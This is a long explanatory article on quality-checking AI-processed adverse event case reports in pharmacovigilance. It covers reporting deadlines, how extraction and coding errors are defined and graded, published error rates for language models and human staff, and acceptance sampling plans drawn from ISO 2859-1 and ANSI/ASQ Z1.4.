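# Sampling AI-processed adverse event reports for quality checks: acceptance sampling, risk-based sampling and their limits

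## Adverse event case reports, AI processing and the checks made on them

Pharmacovigilance means collecting and assessing reports of harm from medicines, and preventing such harm. Clinical trials enrol too few people, for too short a time, to reveal every rare reaction, so companies and regulators keep collecting reports from doctors, pharmacists, patients and medical journals for as long as a medicine is on sale. An individual case safety report (ICSR), or case report, is the structured record of one patient's suspected adverse reaction to a medicine. It is based on a source document, such as an email, a form, a call note or an article. Clerical and medical staff used to prepare case reports by hand. Software now does a growing share of this work, and people compare some or all of the results with the sources.

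### From a message to a submitted case

A valid report has four elements: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, at least one suspected medicine and at least one suspected reaction. In an invented example, a nurse emails a company to say that a 71-year-old woman who takes its blood-pressure tablet fainted at home and spent two nights in hospital. The email contains all four elements but gives no dose, start date or list of other medicines. The company must still process the report and can ask the nurse for the missing details later.

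*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), lists the usual steps in processing a case report as collection, triage, data entry, quality review, medical assessment and transmission to other safety databases, such as those of regulators. CIOMS is a Geneva body whose working groups have shaped drug safety practice since the 1980s. Its fourteenth working group, which wrote the document, brought together regulators, companies and academics and first met in May 2022. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page dates the finished document to 4 December 2025. The document is a consensus on principles and has no legal force.

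The nurse's email goes through roughly these steps. At intake, somebody has to notice that the message describes a possible reaction, which is harder when the facts are in the middle of a complaint about packaging. A duplicate check comes next, because the woman's doctor may have reported the same faint, and two records would make one event look like two. Data entry then moves the facts into fields. Finally, coding replaces the reporter's words with a term from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that "fainted" becomes "Syncope" and a later search will find it together with "passed out" and "blacked out".

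Seriousness is a regulatory category, distinct from severity. A reaction is serious if it causes death, threatens life, leads to or prolongs a hospital stay, leaves lasting disability, involves a birth defect or is medically important in some other way. The two nights in hospital make this reaction serious. Someone also writes the narrative, a short chronological account of the case, and an assessor considers whether the tablet plausibly caused the faint, given when she took it, what happened when she stopped and what else could explain it. Each step builds on the ones before, so a wrong date at data entry can lead to a wrong judgement about causality.

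### The reporting clock

In the EU, a company must submit a serious case to EudraVigilance, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) database, within 15 days of learning of the event, and a non-serious one within 90 days. According to EMA's *EudraVigilance* reporting page, companies submit serious cases from anywhere in the world but non-serious ones only from the European Economic Area. US rules for approved drugs also set a deadline of 15 calendar days, but only for reactions that are serious and unexpected, meaning absent from the product's labelling. Most other US cases go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that.

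These reporting periods determine whether a check can correct a case before it is submitted. Suppose staff draw one sample at the end of a 30-day month. A serious case that arrived on the 3rd was due on the 18th, so the regulator already has it. The same is true of practically every serious case from the first half of the month. If the check finds an error in one of these cases, the company sends an amended report and perhaps fixes the process. Non-serious European cases have a 90-day deadline, so they may not have been submitted yet.

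If an AI system marks the nurse's report as non-serious, the company works to the 90-day deadline and misses the 15-day one. A month-end sample might well catch the mistake, but only after the 15-day deadline has passed. This is one reason to check seriousness early, however the other fields are checked.

### Which steps AI now performs

In 2022 Robert Ball and Gerald Dal Pan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked whether AI was ready for routine use in processing and evaluating case reports. They concluded that it could support several parts of the work, but that full automation was not realistic and human review remained essential. They wrote before large language models (LLMs), the text systems behind current chatbots, had spread into the field. Ball returned to the question as a co-author of *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?* (Wu,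 Xu and colleagues, 2026). Wu, Xu and colleagues regard completeness checks, duplicate detection and the extraction of defined facts as increasingly open to automation, because the inputs and outputs are clear and people can test the results. They still leave causality to experts, because nobody has yet written down the reasoning in steps that a computer could follow.

Published deployments fit that division fairly well. The table draws on CIOMS and on Wu and colleagues.

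| Step | Published uses of AI | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Intake and triage | Screening of journals for EudraVigilance; triage of reports at the Swedish regulator and at companies | Routine in some organisations |
| Duplicate check | Matching of records in the World Health Organization's VigiBase and in the FDA's database | Routine |
| Translation | Translation of source documents into English | Routine at one company, with full human checking |
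| Data entry | Extraction of facts from free text by LLMs | Trials and early projects |
| Coding | Coding of medicine names in VigiBase; methods for coding reactions | Routine for medicine names |
| Seriousness | Classifiers that sort cases | Research; the FDA has named it as a possible use |
| Narrative | Drafts from structured data; summaries | Methods published, little on routine use |
| Causality | Support for the assessor | Experts decide |

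The table probably understates what companies do. CIOMS points out that many of them buy their systems from software vendors, who do not describe them in public. It also notes that much of the published research has never reached routine use, so counting papers could instead overstate what companies do.

Duplicate detection is the most developed use of AI in processing case reports. One regulator, which CIOMS does not name, built a system that discards pairs of reports with too little in common, scores the remaining pairs for similarity, groups the high-scoring reports and picks one to represent each group. An early version found 77% of the known duplicate pairs in a set of vaccine reports and 13% in a set for biological medicines. Of the pairs it flagged, 95% in the vaccine set and 100% in the biological medicines set were duplicates. Later versions did much better in some tests. To validate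 the current version, medical reviewers labelled duplicates among 2,300 reports. By 30 July 2025, the system had screened more than 30 million historical reports and was taking in about 8,000 new ones a day.

People cannot confirm that much output. Reviewers can inspect the groups they come across while studying a particular safety question, but there was still no solid quality assurance plan when the regulator's account was published. This gap matters because the system removes reports from the statistics used to look for new harms. It is the clearest published case of automation being introduced before there was a method for checking it.

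A drug company and its vendor were more cautious with translation. Their translation assistant went live in 2021. In the pilot, on Portuguese, it cut translation effort by about 30%, and the team then added Chinese, Dutch, French, German and Spanish. Fewer than one output in ten now needs a correction. Human translators still check every text, but the team is considering checking only samples, with sizes that depend on the language. A separate trial of an LLM for extracting case data, also among the CIOMS examples, found efficiency gains of up to 39%, again with a human checking every output. That figure is the best result from a proof of concept and may not hold in routine use.

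In a small test, Wu and colleagues measured how well two language models extract safety-relevant concepts from adverse event reports. They used about 800 reports from the FDA's database in which human annotators had marked these concepts. They trained BioBERT, a small model for biomedical text, on 80% of the reports and tested it on the rest. They gave Llama-4, a large general model, instructions but no training on the task. BioBERT had an F1 score of 0.54 and Llama-4 had 0.42. The F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of true items that were extracted, and it reaches 1 only if both are perfect. On a set of vaccine reports, BioBERT scored 0.53 and Llama-4 scored 0.31.

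These scores look very poor, but they need careful interpretation. The scoring was sensitive to exact phrase boundaries, so a model could find the right reaction and still lose marks for starting a word too early. Llama-4 was also no longer a leading model when the paper appeared, and it was given no examples. The comparison is intended only as an illustration and gives no error rate for finished case reports. It does show that fluent output is not necessarily traceable. The large model invented start and end positions in the text and confused labels, which makes it harder for a checker to find where a fact came from.

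### Review, quality control and audit

"Human checking" can refer to quite different activities. In full review, a person looks at every case before submission and can correct each one. In quality control on a sample, staff compare some of the records with their source documents, before or after submission, and use the results to judge the rest. In an independent quality audit, auditors from outside the processing team examine whether the whole system works, including the quality control. They check whether procedures exist, whether staff follow them and whether anyone acted on earlier errors. They may open individual cases to test the system.

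The translation project combines two of these activities. The vendor's translators review every text, and the company, which remains accountable, runs its own quality control on a defined sample of the intake results. The terms are not always used consistently. The regulator with the duplicate system plans "periodic audits" to check whether performance is maintained, which would be closer to quality control than to an audit as the terms are used here.

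The terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop describe how much an AI system does alone. CIOMS adopts the definition of human-in-the-loop in the European Commission's ethics guidelines, which is "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" of the system. Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the system's design and to monitor its operation. CIOMS adds a third term, human-in-command, for the power to decide whether and when to use the system.

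Even the CIOMS report is not entirely consistent about the boundary between human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Its executive summary describes human-on-the-loop as a machine that decides or returns a result by itself, which a human then checks. By that description, the translators who check every finished text might be on the loop, but the account of the translation project puts them in the loop. The chapter's definitions are more useful for sampling because they depend on whether a person can step in at every decision. When staff see only a sample, most cases go through with no person involved, so the arrangement is human-on-the-loop however carefully staff study the sampled cases.

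Neither arrangement suits every task. CIOMS ties the amount of oversight to the harm an undetected error could do, and treats the roles of human and machine as a continuum. It allows for fewer checks once a system has a record of good performance. It also says that an organisation that wants no human in or on the loop of a major process should justify that with a risk assessment.

### What the rules require of checks

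European law requires a company to maintain a description of its pharmacovigilance system. This must cover the computer systems that receive, collate, record and report safety information, and assess whether they are fit for purpose. EMA's *Detailed guide regarding the EudraVigilance data management activities* adds a general expectation of enough trained staff and a quality system likely to produce the desired results. For AI, the EMA's 2024 reflection paper, as CIOMS summarises it, makes the company responsible for validating, monitoring and documenting the performance of its models. The company keeps this responsibility even when a vendor runs the software.

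EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI* (2017), which covers the collection, management and submission of case reports, lets a company verify data entry either systematically or by regular random evaluation. The second option is the legal basis for checking a sample, but its wording doesn't specify a sample size, an interval or a tolerable error rate. Neither the EMA nor the FDA appears to prescribe a sample size for this purpose, and CIOMS discusses reducing the number of samples over time without giving a starting figure. A company therefore has to choose its own sample size and be able to defend it to an inspector.

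The wording also dates from 2017, when people typed in most of the data. Typists' mistakes tend to be scattered across reports, but software can repeat one mistake in every report of a certain kind, so a random evaluation designed for typists may not suit software well.

EMA planned to begin revising Module VI in 2026 to incorporate ICH E2D(R1), a revised international guideline on post-approval safety data that took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. Until the new text is published, companies should apply the guideline's definitions where they are relevant to the existing guidance. EMA's *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* page also lists a July 2025 amendment to the European implementing rules as a reason for updates across the modules. It is not yet known whether the revised module will keep the sentence on random evaluation, so a company that relies on that sentence should watch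 for the draft.

### An invented example: 10,000 reports and 300 checks

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 reports a month. Software extracts the facts, codes them, proposes a seriousness category and drafts the narrative. Staff have time to compare 300 finished records a month with their source documents. Both figures are invented, and the 300 reflects only staff time, not any rule for choosing a sample size.

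The sample is 3% of the month's reports. If every report is equally likely to be selected, each has a 0.03 chance of selection (its inclusion probability), or about one in 33. The other 9,700 reports go out with no such comparison, and checking them all would take about 33 times the present effort. The company could draw the whole sample at month-end, which is convenient but too late for many serious cases. With the same number of checks, it could instead draw about ten of the roughly 330 reports that arrive each day and correct any errors it finds before the 15 days run out.

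The staff draw their sample from a list of finished case reports, called the sampling frame. If the software had mistaken the nurse's email for a packaging complaint and filed it elsewhere, there would be no case report to sample, and none of the 300 checks could have found the mistake.

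## What counts as an error in a case report

Suppose a company's staff compare 300 records with the source documents and find 75 wrong fields. If each record has 50 fields, 0.5% of the 15,000 fields are wrong. If the 75 wrong fields are spread across 67 records, 22% of the records contain an error. Both figures are correct, but an inspector given either one would still not know whether the errors were misspelt street names or missed deaths, or whether another checker would have marked the same 75 fields.

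### Errors per field, per case and per adverse event

An invented example shows how the two percentages are related. Software fills in 50 fields per case and gets each one right 99.5% of the time. The errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one field doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The probability that all 50 fields are right is 0.995^50, or about 0.778, so about 22% of cases contain at least one error. In a month with 10,000 reports, that comes to 2,500 wrong fields in about 2,217 cases. To have errors in only 1% of its cases, the company would need about 99.98% accuracy per field, or one wrong field in 5,000.

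In practice, errors tend to cluster in certain cases. A blurred fax, for example, can cause errors in a dozen fields of one report. The next table, which also uses invented data, has the same 2,500 wrong fields but distributes them differently across the cases.

| Where the 2,500 wrong fields fall | Cases with at least one error | Share of 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One in each affected case | 2,500 | 25% |
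| Independently | 2,217 | 22% |
| Mostly in 1,000 hard-to-read reports | 1,316 | 13% |
| Five in each affected case | 500 | 5% |
| All 50 fields of each affected case | 50 | 0.5% |

In the row for hard-to-read reports, fields are 95.9% accurate in those 1,000 reports and 99.9% accurate in the other 9,000. The pattern in the bottom row could arise if the software filled in 50 records from the wrong patients' documents. The field-level error rate is 0.5% in every row, so no one can tell these situations apart from that figure alone.

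A company also needs a rule for knock-on errors. If a wrong start date also makes the calculated time to onset and the narrative wrong, a checker could count one error or three. It seems better to count the original mistake once and note where it spread, because otherwise the error rate depends on how often a record repeats a fact.

Empty fields cause a similar problem. For *BioDEX*, D'Oosterlinck, Remy and colleagues (2023) matched about 256,000 US case reports with the journal articles behind them, and 74.5% of the reports gave the patient's sex but only 17.9% gave an age group. A hypothetical record with 20 filled fields, one of them wrong, and 30 correctly blank fields is 98% accurate if the blanks count as successes and 95% accurate if they don't. The blanks still need checking, because software can fill a field that should have stayed empty, but they need a separate line in the results.

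Since one case often includes several reactions, a company can also count errors per adverse event. Suppose a patient reports fainting, dizziness, a bruise and a dry cough, and the software records fainting, a bruise and a headache. It found two of the four reported events, a recall of 50%. Two of its three entries are right, a precision of 67%. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.57 here. A count by case would show one wrong case, the same as for a mistyped postcode.

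Some researchers combine several fields into one score, which then depends heavily on how they weight each field. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues gave the drugs and the reactions a third of the score each, and seriousness and the patient's sex a sixth each. A report with only the seriousness wrong therefore scores 83%, the same as a report with only the patient's sex wrong, although a wrong seriousness category can make a company miss the 15-day deadline.

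The choice of unit can also change how good a system looks. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* (2025), a review, cites a test of GPT models for detecting immune-related reactions in clinical notes at two medical centres. The F1 score was 0.56 to 0.59 for individual patients and 0.61 to 0.66 for categories of affected organ. In another study in the review, software caught about 95% of the encounters with a reaction and correctly cleared about 94% of the others, but only about 15% of its alarms were real. This would happen if roughly one encounter in 90 involved a reaction, because false alarms from the other 89 would outnumber the true ones.

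### Wrong, invented, missing and misjudged entries

A single count of errors also mixes mistakes that arise in different ways and need different checks. The case reports in this part are invented. In one, a rheumatologist writes that a man took methotrexate once a week and developed mouth ulcers, but the software records the dose as once a day. This is a wrong entry, meaning that the record misstates a fact given in the source. The error makes a side effect of normal treatment look like the result of an overdose.

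An entry is invented if the source gives nothing to put in the field. For example, a patient telephones on 12 March about a rash from a cream and doesn't mention when she began to use it, and the software enters 12 March as the start date. The call note contains that date, so a checker who only searches the source for it may pass the entry. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) describes the same pattern in data that a GPT model extracted from health research articles. The model rarely fabricated information outright. When it wrongly inserted information, it had usually taken it from another part of the article, for example by giving the baseline sample size as the follow-up sample size.

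As an example of an omission, a hospital doctor's letter about liver damage names the suspected antibiotic in the opening line and lists four other medicines at the end, but the record contains only the antibiotic. An assessor who relies on the record cannot consider whether one of the other medicines caused the damage. *Integrating Medication Leaflets Utilizing FHIR and an LLM-Based Question-Answer Pipeline* (2026) reports a similar weakness in software that extracted facts from medicine leaflets. The software often missed warnings in nested bullet points. It made no formatting mistakes, but its content was often wrong, so an automatic check for valid dates and permitted codes would have passed faulty entries.

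Sometimes a fact is in the narrative but not in the field meant for it. Paternoster-Howe's EMA slides, *Challenges related to recording, measuring, characterising, analysing and improving ADR data quality*, give the example of a long, careful narrative with "only a bare minimum of data structured". A person reading that case still gets all the information, but a search of the structured fields will miss whatever is only in the narrative. A company that relies on such searches should count the empty field as an omission.

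A record can contain a misjudgement even when all its facts are correct. A pharmacist reports that a man's throat swelled after his first dose of an antibiotic and that he struggled to breathe. A paramedic gave him adrenaline at home, and he recovered without going to hospital. The software records all this but marks the case as non-serious because it found no hospital stay. It has missed two seriousness criteria, the threat to life and medical importance. To help judge medical importance, checkers can use a list of important medical events coordinated by EudraVigilance's expert working group. According to the *Pharmacovigilance glossary* (2024), the list uses MedDRA terms and is meant to make seriousness easier to classify.

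Several studies suggest that language models leave things out more often than they make things up. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which tested models on compiling medication lists from electronic health records, found that precision was higher than recall on average for every combination of model and data format. In the ChatGPT study of research articles, the most common error was to mark a field "not specified" when the information was there. Checking each entry in the record won't reveal missing facts, so staff also have to read the source. Estimating how much the software omitted is a separate problem.

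### Grading errors by their consequences

The European Medicines Agency has its own classification of errors for the quality assurance of case reports, in an annex to its guide on EudraVigilance data management. The working definitions below are for the invented company and are based on what could happen if nobody corrected the error.

A critical error could delay action to protect a patient, make the company miss a reporting deadline, or hide a death or another serious reaction from a safety search. A major error could change an assessor's view of the case or put the case in the wrong group in a later analysis, but the case still reaches the regulator on time and with the right seriousness. A minor error would not change anyone's decision. Failing to record the throat swelling as serious is therefore a critical error, and misspelling a street name is a minor one. The definitions need more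 detail to classify harder examples.

A MedDRA term that is close to the right one can be a minor or a major error. Coders choose from more than 78,000 "lowest-level terms", which the dictionary groups under broader "preferred terms", and analysts usually search at the preferred level or above. If the software picks the wrong lowest-level term under the right preferred term, the analysis doesn't change and the error looks minor. But "Clear cell renal cell carcinoma metastatic" belongs under a preferred term that doesn't mention metastasis. A coder who drops the word "metastatic" makes a major error, because it misleads anyone who reads the codes of that case, even though the statistics stay the same.

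If the software codes the nurse's patient as having "Dizziness" instead of "Syncope", the preferred term changes and a search for fainting misses her, though a broader search that groups related terms might still find her. The class of the error therefore depends partly on how the company's analysts search. A company already investigating faints with this tablet could reasonably treat the error as critical.

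The severity of a date error depends even more on context. A woman starts a tablet on 20 June and faints on 6 July, which her doctor writes as 06/07. The software reads the date in the American order and records 7 June, so the faint seems to have happened 13 days before the first tablet. An assessor would probably rule out the tablet as the cause. If the software had recorded 8 July instead, the error in the same field would have been minor. A company that grades errors by field, and treats every date error as minor, would badly underrate the error in this case. The definitions make it a major error, and there is a good argument for treating it as critical whenever the reaction is serious, because the record contains false evidence that the medicine was not the cause.

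In the last example, a daughter asks for a refund on unused tablets and mentions in her final sentence that her father died in hospital. The software records a hospital stay and an unknown outcome. This error is critical because a search for fatal cases would miss the report. It is critical even if the father died of something unrelated to the drug, since the assessor needs to know of the death to judge whether it was related. Under a scheme based only on deadlines, the error would count as minor, because the hospital stay already makes the case serious and the 15-day deadline applies either way.

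If the company also wants a rate per case, it can classify each case by its worst error. It should publish separate counts for each class, because each class needs its own tolerance in a sampling plan and a combined rate can hide many critical errors. More than two million case reports reached the FDA's database in 2025, according to *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). If 99.9% of those reports were free of critical errors, more than 2,000 would still contain at least one.

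### Three standards and three verdicts

A checker can compare a record with the source document, an earlier human entry for the same report or a second expert's opinion. Suppose the nurse had also written that her patient felt woozy all morning before fainting. The software codes both "Dizziness" and "Syncope", but a clerk who processed the same email earlier coded only "Syncope". Judged against the clerk's record, the software has added a wrong term, but judged against the email, the software is right and the clerk missed a term. A second expert might see the wooziness as the start of the faint and agree with the clerk.

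MedDRA's coding guide supports the software's coding here, since it tells coders to select terms for all the information reported and add nothing else. But for some situations it offers both a preferred and an alternative approach, so two companies can code the same words differently and both follow the guide.

The source document is the best standard for facts, but checking a record against it shows only whether the two match. If a nurse typed 71 for a 17-year-old patient, a record that gives the age as 71 contains no processing error but is still wrong about the patient. Sources can also be ambiguous. The study of medicine leaflets had a separate error category for ambiguous sources, because some leaflets covered several strengths of a product without making clear which dose belonged to which strength.

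Earlier human entries are plentiful and easy to obtain, but using them as the standard means counting their mistakes as correct. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) covers US reports on faulty medical devices, which earlier researchers had often found miscoded. Manufacturers choose from 487 codes for the device problem, and the choice can vary with the coder's perspective. The researchers therefore had a language model code the reports again without seeing the manufacturers' codes. A disagreement between the two sets of codes does not by itself show which one is wrong.

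Experts also disagree, especially about unclear reports. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®*, gave 11 coding tasks to 26 of Norway's 33 public-sector coders. Only 36% of the answers exactly matched a standard that the researchers had agreed with a MedDRA trainer. In 30% of the answers coders substituted one term for another, in 18% they left terms out, and in 6% they added unnecessary ones. A twelfth task described a patient with headaches, purple lumps on the chest and a spot like skin cancer. The researchers dropped it from the analysis because they couldn't agree on the right answer themselves.

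The 36% does not show how accurately coders normally work, because Garmann and colleagues chose the tasks for their ambiguity, and an answer matched only if every term in it did. The standard answers averaged about three terms each. If coders got each term right 71% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all three right only 36% of the time.

Other comparisons gave much better results. Garmann and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which FDA experts compared more than 3,000 codes chosen by patient representatives with the regulators' own, and fewer than 3% differed. Agreement can also be high when the categories are broad. In *Adverse events affecting recovery from seasonal influenza vaccination in the hypertensive population* (2025), two trained coders assigned reactions to MedDRA's 1,855 high-level terms with a kappa of 0.85. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It equals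 (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so it is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is the same as chance would produce.

*Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.762 for agreement on causality among experts who judged 337 drug–event pairs from 55 FDA cases. The experts had first run a pilot to align their criteria and worked from tidied-up case data, so agreement in daily work may well be lower.

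D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared separate human reports based on the same article and found an average F1 score of 72% for whole reports. Reports picked at random from the whole dataset scored 24%, mainly because seriousness and sex are easy to guess. The 72% is probably too low, because the scoring counted two correct names for the same drug as a mismatch and some articles describe more than one patient.

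The company could check facts against the source document and have two experts assess judgements, with a third person to settle disputes. It would also need a category for entries that the source can't settle. If reviewers had to mark every such entry right or wrong, the error rate would partly reflect their own habits. Even with a sound standard, reviewers miss some errors.

### Published error rates for software and people

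Few of the recent error rates for language models come from finished case reports. The CIOMS examples don't add any, since the extraction trial's figure measures efficiency and the translation project's covers whole texts. The table gives the closest measurements from 2025 and 2026. Two come from data extraction for reviews of research articles: *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (2025) and *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), where HEOR stands for health economics and outcomes research. The figures for clinical notes come from a 2025 evaluation cited in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*.

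| Task | Unit and sample | Reference standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding safety concepts in FDA case reports (Wu and colleagues) | Marked phrase; about 800 reports | Human annotation | F1 of 0.54 for BioBERT and 0.42 for Llama-4 |
| Writing clinical notes (cited in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*) | Sentence; 12,999 annotated | Manual evaluation | 1.47% invented, 3.45% omitted |
| Extracting data from articles (*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*) | Data point; 484 | Human extraction | 5.2% false, 92.4% correct or satisfactory |
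| Extracting data from articles (*Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*) | Item; apparently 78 per article | Human review | 13.35% incorrect, 5.28% incomplete, 7.92% missing |

The total of 484 follows from the published percentages, as does the figure of 78 items, since the percentages for single articles are all multiples of 1/78. These results don't support ranking the systems, because the ChatGPT-4o study counted "satisfactory" answers as successes, while Wu and colleagues scored much more strictly. The rates also vary within a single study. In the HEOR study, 17.86% of patient characteristics were missing, more than twice the overall rate, and case reports contain many patient characteristics. In the ChatGPT-4o study, false entries were more frequent where the article didn't report the information, so case reports with many blank fields may be more prone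 to them.

The tasks also differ from case processing, because a patient's email may be short, misspelt and mostly about something else, unlike a long but orderly research article. Stronger models have since replaced some of those in the table, so the rates may be too high for current software. The rates are mainly useful for showing which mistakes to look for, and the company should not use any of them as the expected error rate in a sampling plan.

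No comparable error rate turned up for staff who process ordinary case reports, measured as the share of fields they get wrong when checked against the sources. The nearest figures cover only coding. In a study by Tonéatti and colleagues, cited by Garmann and colleagues, two trained coders coded events from HIV trials, and a committee judged 12% of the coding inaccurate. Kralova and colleagues (2023) reviewed reports of medication errors with COVID-19 vaccines in the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's database and found substantial deficiencies in coding, with about half of the 1,500 reported terms given unspecific codes or split between several codes.

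Human reviewers also make mistakes when they extract data from research articles. In the study of the customised ChatGPT, the model was right and the human reviewer wrong in 3.25% of fields in one review and 1.16% in the other. These figures exclude fields that both got wrong, so the reviewers' error rates may have been higher.

Without a human baseline, no one can assess a vendor's claim that its software is as accurate as trained staff. The invented company could build one from cases its staff processed before it adopted the software. It would mix a sample of those with recent AI-processed cases of similar difficulty and have checkers apply the same error definitions to both, ideally without knowing which were which.

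## Acceptance sampling: passing or failing a batch on a sample

A company that has decided what counts as an error must also decide how many errors it will tolerate. Acceptance sampling turns that decision into a fixed rule. Staff check a random sample from a batch of records (a "lot"), and the number of errors they find determines whether the whole lot passes or fails. The best-known plans come from military purchasing, where a buyer could refuse a poor delivery, but the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) also included "data or records" among the things inspectors could sample. The civilian standards that replaced it do the same.

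### The arithmetic of a plan

A plan consists of a lot size N, a sample size n and an acceptance number c, the largest number of errors at which the lot still passes. In a very small invented plan, staff check ten records and accept the lot if at most one is wrong. If 10% of the records in the lot are wrong, the chance that all ten sampled records are right is 0.9^10, or 0.349. The chance that exactly one is wrong is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or 0.387, because the error could be in any of the ten records. The lot therefore passes with probability 0.349 + 0.387, or about 0.74.

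The same reasoning works for any plan. If p is the true error rate, the probability of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n sampled records are wrong. This is the binomial distribution, added up as far as the acceptance number. Plotting the result against p gives the plan's operating characteristic curve, which shows how often the plan would pass lots of each quality.

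The formula doesn't include the lot size because the binomial distribution assumes that each draw leaves the lot unchanged. This isn't strictly true, since staff never check the same record twice, but the difference is negligible for a sample of 200 records from a lot of 10,000. A sample of 200 therefore gives nearly the same protection for a lot of 10,000 as for one of 100,000, although it is 2% of the first and 0.2% of the second.

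The formula assumes that errors are independent, but errors within one case report often aren't. *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (International Organization for Standardization, 1999) deals with this by classifying each item as right or wrong and ignoring any further errors in it. The calculations below follow that rule, so an error rate of 4% means that 4% of cases contain at least one error of the kind in question.

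Any plan has some chance of failing a good lot, called the producer's risk, and some chance of passing a bad one, called the consumer's risk. In the invented company, the producer is the team that runs the software, and the consumers are the assessors and regulators who rely on its records.

Each risk is tied to an error rate. For the producer's risk, this is usually the acceptance quality limit (AQL), the worst average error rate the company considers tolerable over a continuing series of lots. For the consumer's risk, it is the limiting quality, an error rate so high that a lot should have only a small chance of passing, usually 10%.

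### A lot of 10,000 reports in the standard tables

Few companies calculate a plan from the formula, because two closely related standards provide tables of ready-made plans. The current US standard is ANSI/ASQ Z1.4, which dates from 2003 and was last reaffirmed in 2018 (Vandenbemden, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, 2026). Its international counterpart, ISO 2859-1, reached its third edition in January 2026. Both descend from the military standard, and the text of Z1.4, the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003), keeps nearly all the military tables.

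The user picks an inspection level. Level II is the normal choice, level I discriminates less between good and bad lots, and level III discriminates more. Four special levels allow very small samples at much greater risk. The level and the lot size determine a code letter, and the letter and the AQL determine the sample size and acceptance number. A lot of 10,000 at level II has the letter L and a sample of 200. With an AQL of 4%, the acceptance number is 14, so the lot passes with up to 14 wrong cases and fails with 15 or more.

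The invented company can therefore run this plan and have 100 of its 300 monthly checks left over. But one more report in the lot would put the plan beyond the staff's capacity. In QCADVISOR's *Sample Size Table (ISO 2859-1)* (2023), a vendor's copy of the table, the level II sample jumps from 200 to 315 when the lot grows from 10,000 to 10,001. The jump reflects a convention that larger lots should have larger samples because a wrong decision about them has more serious consequences, not a change in the statistics at that point.

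The next table gives the probability that a batch passes at different true error rates. The last column is for a stricter version of the plan, used after repeated failures, with an acceptance number of 12.

| True error rate | Wrong cases in the lot | Average number in the sample | Passes with c = 14 | Passes with c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| 4% | 400 | 8 | 98.5% | 94.0% |
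| 5% | 500 | 10 | 92.2% | 79.6% |
| 6% | 600 | 12 | 77.8% | 57.6% |
| 7% | 700 | 14 | 57.0% | 35.1% |
| 8% | 800 | 16 | 36.0% | 18.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 9.3% | 3.2% |

Under the normal plan, the producer's risk at the AQL is 1.5%. The plan's limiting quality, the error rate at which the consumer's risk falls to 10%, is about 9.9%. Older printed curves differ slightly because the military standard used the Poisson distribution, an approximation to the binomial, for samples of more than 80. For a lot with 10% errors, the Poisson distribution gives a 10.5% chance of acceptance, compared with 9.3% under the binomial.

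### Why an AQL of 4% does not certify that at most 4% are wrong

A lot can pass even when the error rate in its sample is above the AQL. At an AQL of 4%, the table allows 14 errors in a sample of 200, which is 7%. It is easy to misread the AQL as a ceiling on the errors in each lot. Even *ISO 2859-1:2026*, a blog post from the American National Standards Institute, explains an AQL of 1% as allowing no more than one defective item in 100. On that reading, an AQL of 4% would allow only eight errors in a sample of 200.

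The extra six errors protect the producer from having an acceptable lot fail by chance. A lot with 4% wrong yields eight errors in the sample on average, but the number varies between samples. If the acceptance number were eight, such a lot would fail about 41% of the time. Raising it to 14 cuts the failure rate to 1.5%, but also lets through many lots that are well above 4%. A lot with 7% wrong passes a little over half the time, although it contains 300 more wrong cases than a lot at the AQL.

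A pass is therefore good evidence against an error rate of 10% and weak evidence against 7%. It is little help in distinguishing 3% from 5%, since batches at either rate nearly always pass. Staff should report the number of errors along with the pass or fail result, because a month with two errors in the sample and a month with 13 both pass.

The American Society for Quality warns that the AQL alone does not describe the consumer's protection for individual lots. It also limits the term to schemes with rules for tightening or stopping inspection when results are poor. A company that checks 200 cases each month against an acceptance number of 14, but only records failures, is using a number from the standard without the rules that make it effective.

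### Plans that allow fewer errors

A company that wants to keep lots with more than 4% errors from passing can set the limiting quality at 4% and choose the largest acceptance number that gives a lot with that error rate less than a 10% chance of passing. With 200 checks, that number is four. The software's error rate then has to be far below 4% for its lots to pass regularly. Even at a true rate of 2%, more than a third of lots would fail.

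The next table compares four plans that each use 200 checks. The acceptance numbers of eight and four come from the formula, not from a published table.

| True error rate | c = 14 (AQL of 4%) | c = 8 (limiting quality of 7%) | c = 4 (limiting quality of 4%) | c = 0 (no errors allowed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 81.9% |
| 1% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 94.8% | 13.4% |
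| 2% | Over 99.9% | 98.0% | 62.9% | 1.8% |
| 4% | 98.5% | 59.3% | 9.5% | Under 0.1% |
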